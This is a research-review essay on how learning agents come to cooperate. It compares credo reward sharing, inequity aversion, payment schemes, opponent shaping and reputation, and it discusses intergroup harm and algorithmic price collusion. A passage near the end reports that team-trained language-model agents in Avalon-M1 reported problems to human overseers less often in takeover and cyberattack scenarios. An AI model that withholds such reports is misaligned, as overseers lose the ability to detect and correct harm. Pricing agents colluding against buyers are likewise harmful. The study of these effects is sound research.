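The new agents' credos never changed, so the benefit cannot come simply from constant disturbance during training, which was one objection to the 2023 experiment. The result also suggests that self-tuning agents may do worse because they adjust their credos while they learn. But the experiment does not show that the slow learner is good at finding credos, because Tilbury and Radke report no comparison with fixed credos drawn at random.

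Different credos could help by giving each role a suitable incentive. The next table shows a hypothetical case in which four pickers collect 600 apples each while two agents clean. The credos are made up for illustration, not the ones the agents learned.

| Credos | A picker receives | A cleaner receives | Equality after sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (0.2, 0, 0.8) | 440 | 320 | 0.93 |
| Pickers (0.2, 0, 0.8), cleaners (0, 0, 1) | 415 | 369 | 0.97 |
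| All (0, 1, 0), cleaners on different teams | 300 or 600 | 300 | 0.83 |

In the second row, a picker counts its own apple about 2.6 times as much as another picker's, so it still has a clear personal reason to pick. A cleaner would count its own apple only 1.25 times as much as a picker's, so it has little reason to leave the river. When all agents have the same credo, they must learn by trial and error who will clean. Different credos may partly settle this in advance, which would help with the coordination failure that left too many agents at the river under full sharing.

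Giving all six new agents the average of the learned credos would test whether the differences between agents matter. If they did just as well as agents with the learned credos, the differences would not matter, and the slow learners would only have found a better average. McKee and colleagues' experiments with mixed populations left the same question open.

Self-tuning has a practical advantage even if it does not find the best credos. The 2023 study needed 168 training runs to try 21 shared credos eight times each. If each of six agents can have any of the 21 credos, there are about 86 million combinations, too many to test one by one. A self-tuning population explores some of them in a single run. However, a designer who controls all the agents could also run an automated search to maximise the population's reward directly, as Durugkar and colleagues did to find the best mixtures of preferences.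 Letting each agent maximise its own income makes more sense where no such designer exists, but that is also where a picker's temptation to stop sharing is most dangerous.

### Agents that choose their teams

In all these experiments, agents could change how much they shared with their team but not which team they were on. *Agents Incorporating Identity and Dynamic Teams in Social Dilemmas* (Tilbury and Hoey, 2022) proposes a version of Cleanup in which agents can form teams, switch between them or remain alone. Teammates share all their reward equally, and a team can be as large as the whole population. The paper describes a plan and its expected outcomes but reports no results.

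The agents would also have identities. Tilbury and Hoey take the idea from identity economics, a model by George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton in which people gain or lose depending on how well they live up to the norms of their social category. In Cleanup, an identity is an inborn skill. A river cleaner removes more waste at once than other agents, and an apple picker harvests more apples at once. The agents have to discover their identity by playing.

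Tilbury and Hoey expect identities alone to make the dilemma worse, because skilled pickers have even more to gain by staying in the orchard. They expect teams to help, since a skilled cleaner can stay at the river as long as its teammates share their apples. They are unsure whether agents can learn to combine the two.

It is also unclear whether pickers would do better with cleaners on their teams. Suppose four pickers collect 600 apples each while two agents clean, all with ordinary skills. A picker that shares equally with one cleaner receives 300. If it leaves the team and the cleaner keeps cleaning, it receives 600. But if the cleaner starts picking instead, the harvest may fall to between 38 and 50 per cent of its former size, the range that fits the agents' behaviour in the 2023 study. Each of the five pickers would then receive 182 to 240 apples.

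A picker would rather share with a cleaner than lose the cleaner, but would prefer that another picker did the sharing. If agents could choose their teams freely, all the pickers might wait for someone else to team up with the cleaners. The outcome would depend greatly on how often agents can switch teams. Tilbury and Hoey planned to vary this, and to lock agents into their teams after a certain time or number of changes. A lock would stop pickers from abandoning a cleaner as soon as the river is clean, but it would also leave teams stuck with members that do no work.

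## Other ways learning agents come to cooperate

Credo changes agents' objectives to include other agents' rewards. Other methods leave each agent seeking only its own reward, but change its surroundings so that cooperating earns it more reward, for example by letting agents reward, punish or avoid one another. An agent whose objective includes its teammates' rewards can be expected to help them, so the main questions are how much weight those rewards need and whether the agent can learn to act on them. It is more surprising when a team-focused agent helps outsiders. If a fully selfish agent cooperates, either its surroundings make cooperation more rewarding or it underestimates what it could earn by defecting.

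If credo is a transfer of reward and not a motive, agents stay selfish and only the rewards they receive change. Even then, credo differs from the payments described below, because an agent's teammates receive the same share of its reward however they behave.

### Preferences about how reward is divided

Credo adds up rewards. Two older kinds of social preference compare them instead. Edward Hughes and colleagues gave learning agents inequity aversion in 2018, using a 1999 model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. As Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, write it, agent i learns from

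$$\hat r_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j-e_i,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i-e_j,0)$$

Here e is a running total of an agent's rewards in which older rewards count less. α weights the penalty for earning less than others (envy), and β weights the penalty for earning more (guilt).

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with b = 5 and c = 1, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 6 more than the cooperator. If only the current round counts, guilt lowers the defector's payoff from 5 to 5 − 6β, which is less than the 4 from mutual cooperation when β is above 1/6. But envy lowers the cooperator's payoff from −1 to −1 − 6α, which makes cooperating with a defector even less attractive. Inequity aversion can therefore make mutual cooperation stable, but mutual defection remains stable too. A sufficiently generous credo makes mutual defection unstable, because cooperating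 becomes better whatever the other agent does. The best proportions of guilt and envy differ from game to game, according to *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023).

Agents with a social value orientation, such as those of McKee and colleagues, lose reward in proportion to the gap between the actual division of reward and their target.

Wei and colleagues combined concern for others with concern for fairness in one formula:

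$$u = \left(w\,r_{\text{self}}^{\,\rho} + (1-w)\,r_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

They apply the formula to agents' expected future rewards, not to rewards already earned. With ρ = 1, the formula is a weighted average, and lower values of ρ give more influence to whichever agent has less. In Cleanup, they use w = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. With these values, an agent gives the other's reward more weight than its own, which no credo allows.

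The formula also gives agents little utility when they specialise. If two agents pick five apples each, each has a utility of 5. If one picks all ten, the picker has a utility of 0.02 and the other agent 1.7. This probably explains why most of these pairs shared the cleaning instead of splitting into a cleaner and a free-rider. The table shows each pair's combined reward per time step.

| Agents' objective | Cleanup, ten runs | Harvest, one random seed |
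|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Full common interest | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Own reward only | 0.12 | 0.49 |

Wei and colleagues tuned w and ρ separately for each game. The Cleanup figures come from the version with the unreliable cleaning beam, in which nine of ten pairs shared the cleaning. When the beam always worked, six of ten pairs did.

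### When rewards are hidden or hard to compare

Methods that compare rewards can go wrong when agents are in different positions. Demir and colleagues give the example of two prisoners, one with a prior conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If both cooperate, the disadvantaged prisoner serves six years and the other serves one. If only the disadvantaged prisoner defects, they serve five and three. Defection narrows the gap from five years to two, so envy gives this prisoner an extra reason to defect. Demir and colleagues therefore rescale each agent's running total by the lowest and highest values it has reached so far. They report that cooperation then emerges faster in asymmetric versions of standard games.

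Credo doesn't have this problem. Adding five years to one prisoner's sentence would lower the average reward by the same amount whatever anyone did, so no agent's best move would change. Credo is still sensitive to the units of each agent's reward.

All of these preferences require access to other agents' rewards. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* replaces those rewards with estimates. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does, then applies the same model to the other agents' observations and actions, in effect estimating what it would have earned in their place.

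In Clean Up, inequity-averse agents that used these estimates produced more than agents that saw the true rewards, and their worst-off agent earned more than twice as much. In Commons Harvest, agents with access to the true rewards produced the most, but nearly all the extra went to one agent. During training, the method needs every agent's observations and actions, which may be as hard to obtain as rewards. The estimates match the others' rewards only if all agents are rewarded for the same events. Teammates could in principle estimate each other's rewards this way, which would relax one of credo's main requirements.

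### Payments between agents

A selfish agent may cooperate if others reward it for doing so. In LIO (learning to incentivize other learning agents), each agent learns how much to reward the others for their actions, which takes time and requires it to see those actions. MATE (mutual acknowledgment token exchange) instead uses a token of fixed value x. If both agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate, each gains 2x. If only one cooperates, it gains x and the defector loses x.

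When b = 5, c = 1 and x is above 1, cooperating is the better move whatever the other agent does. But two cooperators together receive 4x that is not deducted from any agent's reward, so the tokens add reward to the game, unlike a credo that all agents share.

A fixed token also has to match the scale of the payoffs, so if they all become ten times as large, the token must too. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, DRIVE, that adjusts to this scale automatically. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its latest reward to its neighbours. A neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one. With two agents, the method adds this difference to the first agent's reward and subtracts it from the neighbour's.

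If a defector reports 5 to a cooperator it has long exploited, whose average is therefore −1, the reply is −6. This leaves the defector with −1 and the cooperator with 5. Because the payoffs are swapped, cooperating is better than defecting by 5 whatever the other agent does. Altmann and colleagues base their proof on this case. But the penalty reaches its full size only if the exploitation continues. If the cooperator has averaged 4 until now, the reply is only about −1, so a first defection earns about 4, the same as cooperating.

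Altmann and colleagues tested the methods in the Prisoner's Dilemma, in Harvest with twelve agents, and in Coin with two or four. In Coin, an agent gains 1 for any coin it collects, but if the coin is another agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. They ran each method 20 times for 4,000 training rounds. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE were the most cooperative methods in Coin and Harvest. The researchers then rescaled the rewards during training, so that they grew steadily to five times their original size, shrank to about 2 per cent of it, jumped to ten times and more, or oscillated. The first three changes hardly affected DRIVE, and it recovered quickly from dips when rewards oscillated. Cooperation under MATE fell in every case except steady growth in Harvest, and LIO stayed robust only in Coin with four agents.

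The size of MATE's token explains why it fails when rewards grow, but not why it fails when they shrink, because a token of 1 is then more than large enough. The comparison with inequity aversion is also weak, because Altmann and colleagues set the guilt weight β to 0.05, while their payoff table implies that guilt prevents defection in their Prisoner's Dilemma only if β is above 1/3.

DRIVE's main weakness is that it depends on honest messages. A defector that doesn't report its reward keeps the full 5, as Altmann and colleagues acknowledge in their analysis of agents that break the rules. They argue that a silent agent also loses the benefits of later exchanges, but in the two-player game those benefits go mainly to cooperators. If different owners build the agents, something would have to enforce the reporting.

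### Reciprocity and opponent shaping

A selfish agent also has a reason to cooperate if its partner responds to what it does. Opponent shaping extends this idea from the partner's next move to the partner's learning. An ordinary policy-gradient learner adjusts its parameters θ₁ to increase its expected reward V₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating the other agent's parameters θ₂ as fixed. The best-known method, LOLA, increases

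$$V_1(\theta_1,\ \theta_2+\Delta\theta_2)$$

where Δθ₂ is the other agent's next learning step. That step depends on how the first agent behaves, so the first agent can learn to make cooperation profitable for the other.

Methods of this kind need access to the other agent's parameters, and they require a lot of computation for large networks. Altmann and colleagues therefore reused results from earlier papers for LOLA and a later method, POLA, instead of rerunning them. In Coin with two agents, POLA produced more cooperation than LOLA, LIO and inequity aversion, but less than DRIVE and MATE.

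Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, need only the other agent's visible actions. Agent i learns its own value function Q and then adds a second term:

$$Q_i^C = Q_i(s,a_i,a_j) + \kappa\,Q_i(s,\hat a_j,a_i)$$

The second term estimates what agent i would earn in the other agent's place. Here â is the other agent's predicted response and κ is a weight. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent prefers to cooperate if κ is above c/b, which is 0.2 in the Waterloo game. The agent never receives anyone else's reward, but it is no longer selfish, because it values an estimate of the other agent's results.

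An agent with only this concern can be exploited. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation pays each player 3, the altruistic agent earned 0.7 against a selfish PPO learner, which earned 3.7. Morri and colleagues therefore gave the agent a second, hostile policy, which subtracts the swapped term instead of adding it. The agent keeps a running total of how far its partner's actions fall short of what it expects from a cooperator. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps and then returns to cooperation.

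The PPO partner then had a selfish reason to cooperate. Two PPO learners earned a total of 2 per round, while a PPO learner and the reciprocal agent together earned 5.99 out of a possible 6. This worked even when both agents learned at the same time. QMIX, a value-decomposition method that trains both agents on their combined reward, failed to reach the best outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in two other simple games.

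Punishment was less useful in CleanUp-Lite, a version of Cleanup for two agents on a 4 by 5 grid. Over five runs, two PPO learners earned 14 ± 5, a PPO learner paired with the reciprocal agent earned 16 ± 2, and one paired with a purely altruistic agent earned 18 ± 5. The ranges overlap, but the ranking makes sense if the main difficulty is dividing the work. The reciprocal agent tried to knock out its partner about 60,000 times during training, compared with 11,000 when two altruistic agents played each other.

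The method has been shown only for two players with the same available actions. Morri and colleagues write that the agent cannot access the other player's policy, yet their formula for updating the agent's behaviour averages over that policy. An implementation would have to use the predicted policy instead.

### Reputation among strangers

In a large population, an agent rarely meets the same partner twice in a row, but it can still reciprocate if it knows how a stranger has treated others. Under the simplest rule, an agent that cooperates gets a good reputation and one that defects gets a bad one. Geng and colleagues consider agents that help only those in good standing. This behaviour is stable if

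$$\gamma q > \frac{c}{b}$$

where q is the chance that an agent knows its counterpart's reputation. With b = 5, c = 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, knowing it in just over one meeting in five is enough. The calculation assumes that agents already refuse to help anyone with a bad reputation and only have to learn how to treat the rest.

Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let agents learn the rule for judging others too. In their method, COOPER, each agent gives every other agent a score between −1 and 1. The agent's network has three parts. One combines the agent's scores with those of its neighbours, which amounts to gossip. Another updates a partner's score after each game, using the last two encounters, and the third chooses how to act. All three learn only from the rewards of the game.

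The main experiments used a benefit of 0.5 and a cost of 0.3, which makes the dilemma much harder than it is at the usual Waterloo benefit-to-cost ratio of five to one. These results are for networks in which a few agents have many neighbours and most have few.

| Population | Rate of cooperation |
|---|---|
| 10 agents | 0.73 |
| 30 agents | 0.40 |
| 60 agents | 0.34 |
| 10 agents that may gossip dishonestly | 0.47 |
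| 10 agents that all start with the highest reputation | 0.38 |

Song and colleagues suspect that cooperation falls in larger populations because gossip takes longer to spread. The larger populations also had no more training steps than the small one, so they may have needed longer to learn. In a separate test with ten agents, COOPER produced more cooperation than LOLA and another opponent-shaping method, possibly because those methods made poor use of the reputation scores.

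When every agent was connected to every other, a strange norm emerged. Agents tended to defect against partners they had just cooperated with and to cooperate after mutual defection. Song and colleagues describe this as a Nash equilibrium, but their account of the rule suggests otherwise. An agent lowers its partner's score whenever it cooperates and raises the score whenever it defects, so it alternates between the two moves whatever the partner does. Two agents that alternate together earn 0.2 and 0 in turn, an average of 0.1. A partner that always defects against an alternating agent earns 0.5 and 0, an average of 0.25, so the norm rewards defectors, at least in this simplified form.

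### Networks and the number of partners

Cooperation also depends on how many possible partners each agent has. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) trained 32 selfish DQN agents on 100 networks of each of three types, with the benefit of cooperation set at five times its cost. Each agent played randomly chosen neighbours and could see a neighbour's previous move. In random networks where each pair had more than a 20 per cent chance of a link, which gives each agent more than about six neighbours on average, most populations ended in complete mutual defection.

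Son and colleagues explain this by likening having many neighbours to having a low discount factor. When a partner copies its opponent's last move, an agent benefits from lasting cooperation only if it expects similar treatment soon. An agent with many neighbours keeps meeting partners with different strategies, so it has less reason to value their future cooperation. In a second type of network, agents had four neighbours on average, but random rewiring shortened the paths between them. Defection was again more common when paths were shorter, probably because it spread faster.

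This seems to conflict with COOPER, where shorter paths should help. But the links in COOPER carry information about who can be trusted, while those in the experiments by Son and colleagues carry only the effects of other agents' behaviour.

Agents that could choose their partners cooperated even when they could choose from the whole population. But letting them see a partner's identity reduced cooperation when they could see only one past move. Mutual cooperation then fell below 30 per cent of games, compared with more than half when they could see five or ten past moves. Son and colleagues argue that a defector needs to learn to exploit only one victim, while a popular cooperator must learn to retaliate against each exploiter separately.

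### How much the future must count

Reciprocity and reputation work through later rewards, so they fail if agents care too little about the future. Geng and colleagues use one test for all such mechanisms. A pattern of cooperation is stable if, in every situation, the action it prescribes brings a strictly higher discounted return than any alternative, given how the other agents behave. They show that Q-learners and a common class of policy-gradient learners stay near a pattern that passes this test.

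The test also covers groups. Suppose k agents can each pay into a fund that multiplies contributions by r_A in good times and r_B in bad times, then divides the result equally. Each defector makes bad times more likely, and only full cooperation restores good times. If γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1, cooperation is stable when

$$k < r_A + \gamma(r_A-r_B)$$

With multipliers of 2.8 and 1.2, a group of four can sustain cooperation only if the discount factor is above 0.75. A group of five cannot sustain it however patient its members are, because each member has too little influence on the future of the fund.

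Passing the test doesn't mean learners will find cooperation, since mutual defection is often stable too. In the simulations, agents started from defection and escaped it partly by chance. Agents that learned from smaller batches of experience had noisier estimates, and in a game where both cooperation and defection were stable, they switched to cooperation sooner.

The Waterloo agents are patient enough for most of these mechanisms, but they lack the information to respond to one another's past moves. If an agent's label showed its reputation instead of its team, cooperation could be stable among selfish agents with the same patience.

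### What teams add

The methods differ most in what agents need to know and in what someone else must provide.

| Method | What an agent needs to know | What else the method requires |
|---|---|---|
| Credo | Its counterpart's team, to treat outsiders differently | Someone to read all rewards and mix them |
| Inequity aversion, social value orientation | Others' rewards, or estimates of them | Comparable rewards and well-chosen weights |
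| DRIVE | Reports from its neighbours | Honest reporting |
| LOLA | How the other agent learns | Heavy computation |
| Reciprocal Q-augmentation | The other agent's actions | Two players with the same actions |
| COOPER | Who each agent is, and its recent behaviour | Honest gossip |

Agents in teams can learn to cooperate without remembering earlier games, telling individuals apart or punishing defectors. In Son and colleagues' experiments, selfish agents could see a partner's last move but still mostly defected once they had more than about six neighbours. Radke and colleagues' Waterloo Prisoner's Dilemma had nearly the same population size and the same ratio of benefit to cost. Its agents, in fifteen teams of two, saw only a team label, yet most of their games were cooperative. The label alone cannot explain this, because selfish agents also saw it and defected. The two studies differ in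 other ways too, but together they suggest that sharing reward with a single teammate can lead to cooperation where a short memory does not.

Someone must set the agents' rewards, and separate owners would need a binding contract like the one Willis and colleagues describe. Reciprocal Q-augmentation suits such owners better because one can deploy it without the other's consent.

None of the experiments described here compares credo with these methods. Altmann and colleagues cite the 2022 work on teams but don't test teams. The nearest evidence is that full sharing did worse than two of the methods, the altruism and fairness preference from Wei and colleagues and the reciprocal method from Morri and colleagues. But several credos also beat full sharing in Cleanup, so these results don't show that either method would do better than a well-chosen credo.

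## When loyalty to a team does not benefit everyone

In the Waterloo games, a team could help outsiders or free-ride on them, but it had little to gain by attacking them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the worst an agent can do to an outsider is withhold a benefit. In Cleanup, agents can fire a beam at others, but a team that drives away another team's cleaner soon has fewer apples to pick. This is why one team in 3/2 did better by free-riding on the other two. Team-focus gives no weight to what outsiders lose. When harming outsiders benefits the team, team-focus can therefore give an agent a reason to harm them that a selfish agent would not have.

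### A gain of 3 for the team and a loss of 5 for others

Suppose six agents play in three teams of two. One of them can take an action that costs it 1 and gives its teammate 4, so the team gains 3. The four outsiders lose 5 between them. The credo formula gives these changes in the agent's reward:

| Credo (ψ, φ, ω) | Change in the agent's reward | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | −1.00 | Refuses |
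| (0, 1, 0) | +1.50 | Acts |
| (0, 0, 1) | −0.33 | Refuses |
| (0, 0.2, 0.8) | +0.03 | Acts |
| (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | +0.63 | Acts |

Of the three full-focus credos, only team-focus leads to the harmful action. The selfish agent refuses because it would lose 1, though it would act if it received the team's gain of 3 itself. The system-focused agent refuses because the population would lose 2. If every team takes the action once and the harm falls evenly, each team gains 3 and loses 5, so a population of loyal agents ends up worse off than a population of selfish ones.

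Adding system-focus helps less than one might expect, because the formula divides the team's gain by two agents and the population's loss by six. Without self-focus, an agent takes the action when its team-focus exceeds 2/11, or about 0.18. An agent would take the action under ten of the 21 credos in the 2023 experiments, including four of the five that did best in Cleanup.

Defecting against an outsider in the Prisoner's Dilemma with b = 5 is a similar choice, because the team gains 1 and the outsider loses 5. Most of the Waterloo agents gave up that gain, although their reward included no incentive to do so. They might not give up a gain that is three times as large and easier to detect.

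### Rival groups in the laboratory

Researchers have studied this kind of conflict in experiments with people for decades. Bornstein (2002), in *Intergroup Conflict*, set out a family of "team games" that separate individual, group and collective interests, much as credo does. The best known is the intergroup Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version that Weisel and Zultan used in *Social Motives in Intergroup Conflict*, each of three group members starts with 140 units and can pay 50 to give every member of the group, including themselves, 30. A contributor therefore loses 20, while the group as a whole gains 40. In the ordinary game, contributing has no other effect, and everyone ends with 180 if all contribute.

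In the intergroup game, each contribution also takes 30 from every member of a rival group of three. The rivals lose 90 in total while the contributor's group gains a net 40, so the six players together lose 50. If all six contribute, each ends with 90 instead of the 140 they started with. Selfish players who keep their money would reach the best joint outcome.

People nevertheless contribute more when contributing harms a rival group. Gary Bornstein and Meyrav Ben-Yossef found in 1994 that contributions roughly doubled. To find out why, Weisel and Zultan ran an experiment with 444 participants that included a version in which only one group could harm the other. People changed their behavior when they were exposed to harm, but not when they could inflict it. They contributed more if they saw the threat as directed at their group, and less if they saw it as directed at themselves. *Realistic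 threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025) reports that threat also drives conflict in simulated groups of language-model agents.

Few people seem to want to harm the other group for its own sake. In experiments by Nir Halevy and colleagues, players could help their own group with or without harming the rivals, and they put much less money into the harmful option. Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, found a similar reluctance among football fans and supporters of political parties, except when moral views defined the other group. A fully team-focused agent has no such reluctance. It is indifferent between the two options if they help its team equally, and chooses the harmful one if that helps its team slightly more.

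Experience can also weaken the conflict. In Goren and Bornstein's *The Effects of Intragroup Communication on Intergroup Cooperation*, people who played the intergroup game repeatedly without talking to each other gradually learned that they did not gain by taking part. Selfish learning agents should also learn not to take part, which would benefit both groups in this game. Team-focused agents would not, because each contribution raises their team's mean reward by 13.3.

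### How loyalty and hostility can evolve together

In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) asked how people could have evolved parochial altruism, which combines sacrifice for one's own group with hostility to others. They simulated 20 groups of 26 people. An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which the whole group shares. When two groups meet peacefully, a tolerant person gains 0.001 from each tolerant member of the other group, while a parochial person gains nothing. Only parochial altruists fight in wars.

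Neither trait does well alone. Altruists earn less than other members of their group, and parochial people miss out on peaceful exchange. But groups with many fighters tend to win wars, and their offspring take the places of the people killed in the losing group. The simulated population therefore spends most of its time near one of two states:

| | Peaceful state | Warlike state |
|---|---|---|
| Share of parochial altruists | 4% | About two thirds |
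| Share of meetings between groups that are hostile | 24% | About three quarters |

In the warlike state, 3.6 per cent of the population die in war each generation. The population can move from peace to war in fewer than 200 generations.

Parochial altruism spreads because it helps a group defeat others, although it makes the population as a whole poorer. If everyone were tolerant and selfish, each person would gain 26 × 0.001 = 0.026 from another group. If everyone were a parochial altruist, each would gain only 0.01 from the group's shared benefit, before counting deaths in war. Choi and Bowles show only that parochialism and altruism could have evolved together in early humans.

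### Sellers that cooperate against buyers

Cooperation can also harm outsiders without any fighting. Two sellers face a social dilemma because each gains by undercutting the other, but both earn more if both keep prices high. If they cooperate to keep prices high, their customers pay more. In zero-sum games, where one side's gain is always another's loss, anything an alliance gains comes at the expense of players outside it. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) found that standard independent learners failed to form alliances in such games, but could form them when able to make contracts.

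Independent learners can do better as sellers. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners that set prices. On average, prices rose about two thirds of the way from the competitive level of 1.473 to the monopoly level of 1.925. According to the demand formula for this market, going all the way would raise the sellers' joint profit by about 0.23 per period. It would lower consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, by about 0.39. Buyers would lose 5.1 for every 3 that the sellers gained, almost the same ratio as in the example above. (These figures are not in the paper.)

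The sellers shared no reward. If they had pooled their profits as a team, neither would have had any reason to undercut the other. If the population consisted only of the two sellers, full common interest would not protect the buyers either, because credo gives no weight to anyone outside the population whose rewards it averages.

Economists disagree about what keeps such prices high. Emilio Calvano and colleagues argued in 2020 that their learners punished price cuts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that a simple one-period cut lost money in 92 per cent of pairs. But the best possible deviation, which the sellers had not found, raised a seller's profit by 17.5 per cent on average. When the researchers stopped the learning and matched sellers from different pairs, the gap between the sellers' prices and the competitive price shrank by 80 per cent.

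In the Prisoner's Dilemma, too, team-focused agents kept cooperating with outsiders although defecting would have earned them a higher reward. The resemblance is only partial, because the sellers, unlike the Waterloo agents, can see each other's last move. Still, learners that overlook a profitable deviation can benefit everyone in one game and harm customers in another. Better learning algorithms may not solve the problem, since *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that deep reinforcement learning reached collusion faster than Q-learning in some runs.

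A regulator can make sellers consider buyers' losses by charging sellers for the harm. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) draws on a 2005 model by Joseph Harrington. In that model, a fixed fine does not change the price a cartel eventually settles on, but a higher multiple of damages or a greater chance of detection lowers it. In the example with a gain of 3 and a loss of 5, the action becomes unprofitable once the chance of detection multiplied by the damage multiple exceeds 0.6. Double damages would be enough if the regulator detected more than three cases in ten.

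### Telling language models that they are on a team

An experimenter can put a language model on a team by saying so in its prompt. Unlike training on a team's reward, this does not change the model's weights. It gives the model information or a goal, which the model may follow or ignore.

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, used only prompts. Six copies of a model played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma under three conditions, with five tournaments per condition. In the first, every agent played every other agent for a personal score. In the second, two teams of three competed for the higher total, and agents played only the opposing team. In the third, the teams also competed, but agents played teammates as well as opponents and had both a personal and a team goal. The table shows how often the agents cooperated.

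| Model | Individuals | Opposing team only | Teammates and opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Phi4 reasoning | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Cogito 14B | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Two of the three models cooperated most in the third condition, but they may not have treated the other team any better. Six of the 15 matches in that condition were between teammates, compared with none in the second. If all matches were equally long, Phi4 could have reached its overall rate of 43 per cent by cooperating 88 per cent of the time with teammates and still only 13 per cent of the time with the other team. Tonini and Galke also attribute the increase mainly to matches within teams. The pattern resembles that of the Waterloo agents at b = 2, which cooperated only with teammates.

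Qwen3 and Phi4 also cooperated more in the first round of a match, before they had information about who their opponent was. But in the third condition the opponent had a 40 per cent chance of being a teammate, so this is weak evidence of a tendency to cooperate with outsiders.

A team label may have little effect by itself. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) put eight agents into two arbitrarily named groups, let them share points for ten rounds, and then asked each to divide ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. When agents could keep nothing for themselves, the label alone led GPT-4.1 mini to give its own group 6.2 more points. When agents could keep points, the label's effect fell to 1.8 points, and the history of earlier rounds added another 3.8. History added about 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models tested.

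Chen then replaced the real history with invented ones. When an agent's own group appeared to have favoured the other group, all 15 models favoured the other group too. GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 decisions after real play, but gave its own group 5.6 more points after a history in which each group favoured itself. Claude Opus 5.5 gave its own group only 0.8 more points after the same history. Most of these models seem to copy what they have seen groups do, so whether a team helps outsiders may depend on how its first members behave. However, Chen's game is not a social dilemma, because giving away a point doesn't create extra value.

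Labels can also reduce cooperation within a team. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that agents cooperated less when the prompt named each agent's model family, even though they succeeded or failed as a team. The experimenters traced the effect to the labels, rather than to real differences between the models, by giving some agents false labels.

The prompted experiment closest to credo varies how much of a team's reward an agent receives. In Malenfant (2026), *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, an agent can earn 0.35 for its own work or pay a cost k to discover a hazard that threatens its partner. If it helps, the pair earns a team reward of 1, of which the agent receives a share α. Helping therefore pays if

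$$\alpha > 0.35 + k$$

With k = 0.10, the agent needs at least 45 per cent of the team reward. The share at which GPT-5.6 Sol began to help differed from the formula by only 0.013 on average, compared with 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra. However, Fable 5 helped in 98 per cent of decisions where helping lowered its own payoff, even though it always identified the option that gave it the higher payoff. Opus 4.8 helped in 46 per cent of such decisions.

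### Training language models on individual and shared rewards

Training on individual reward can override such generosity. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models started out cooperative but learned to exploit others when trained in social dilemmas with standard reinforcement learning. Training that accounted for how the other agent learns raised the joint payoff in three two-player games.

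What a model learns also depends on its training partner. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to set prices for its own profit. It charged close to the competitive price when trained against copies of itself. It learned to keep prices at the monopoly level when trained against a rival that copied its last price, and to match price cuts when trained against a rival that kept undercutting it. When paired with each other, copies of this last version could earn nearly full cartel profits, and in four of nine runs they responded to a 10 per cent price cut strongly enough to make it unprofitable.

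In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter language model on a shared reward. The model works as an organisation with a chief executive and up to eight specialists. All the agents use the same weights, and training reinforces everything they write according to the organisation's result, without estimating each agent's contribution. In credo terms, this is full common interest within a single team. After training, organisations with eight specialists scored 39.0 per cent on a test of mathematical proofs, compared with 23.8 per cent for the same model working alone.

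The agents also became less willing to report problems to people outside the organisation. Zarov and colleagues tested them in scenarios involving a takeover, a cyberattack and a doctored safety report. No agent seized control or joined the attack, and at least 99 per cent of the agents asked to sign the report refused. But reporting to human overseers declined persistently in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios, and in the safety report scenario it fell during training before recovering. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because training never rewarded external reporting, but their experiments do not establish the cause. A comparison with agents trained on individual rewards would show whether sharing rewards contributed.

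Neither this experiment nor the pricing one has several teams that each share reward internally, so they do not show whether language models would reproduce the Waterloo results on cooperation with outsiders or on the advantage of small teams over full sharing.

### Could small groups lead to wider cooperation?

A defender of teams could reply that people and agents first learn to cooperate in small groups and then extend the habit. Theories of multilevel selection support the first half of this argument. They hold that selfish members do better than altruists within a group, but groups with many altruists do better than groups with few. In Choi and Bowles's payoffs, an altruist pays c to produce a benefit b that its group shares. If people reproduced in proportion to these payoffs, with no limit on group size, altruism would spread when

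$$Fb > c$$

where F is the share of the variation in altruism that lies between groups and not within them. The condition has the same form as νb > c, the corrected condition for Waterloo agents that cannot tell teammates from outsiders. With b = 0.02 and c = 0.01, F would have to exceed one half. Groups must therefore differ greatly, which is easier when they are small and few people move between them. In the simulation, a quarter of each generation moves to a randomly chosen group, and productive groups cannot grow except by conquest, so altruism needs war to survive.

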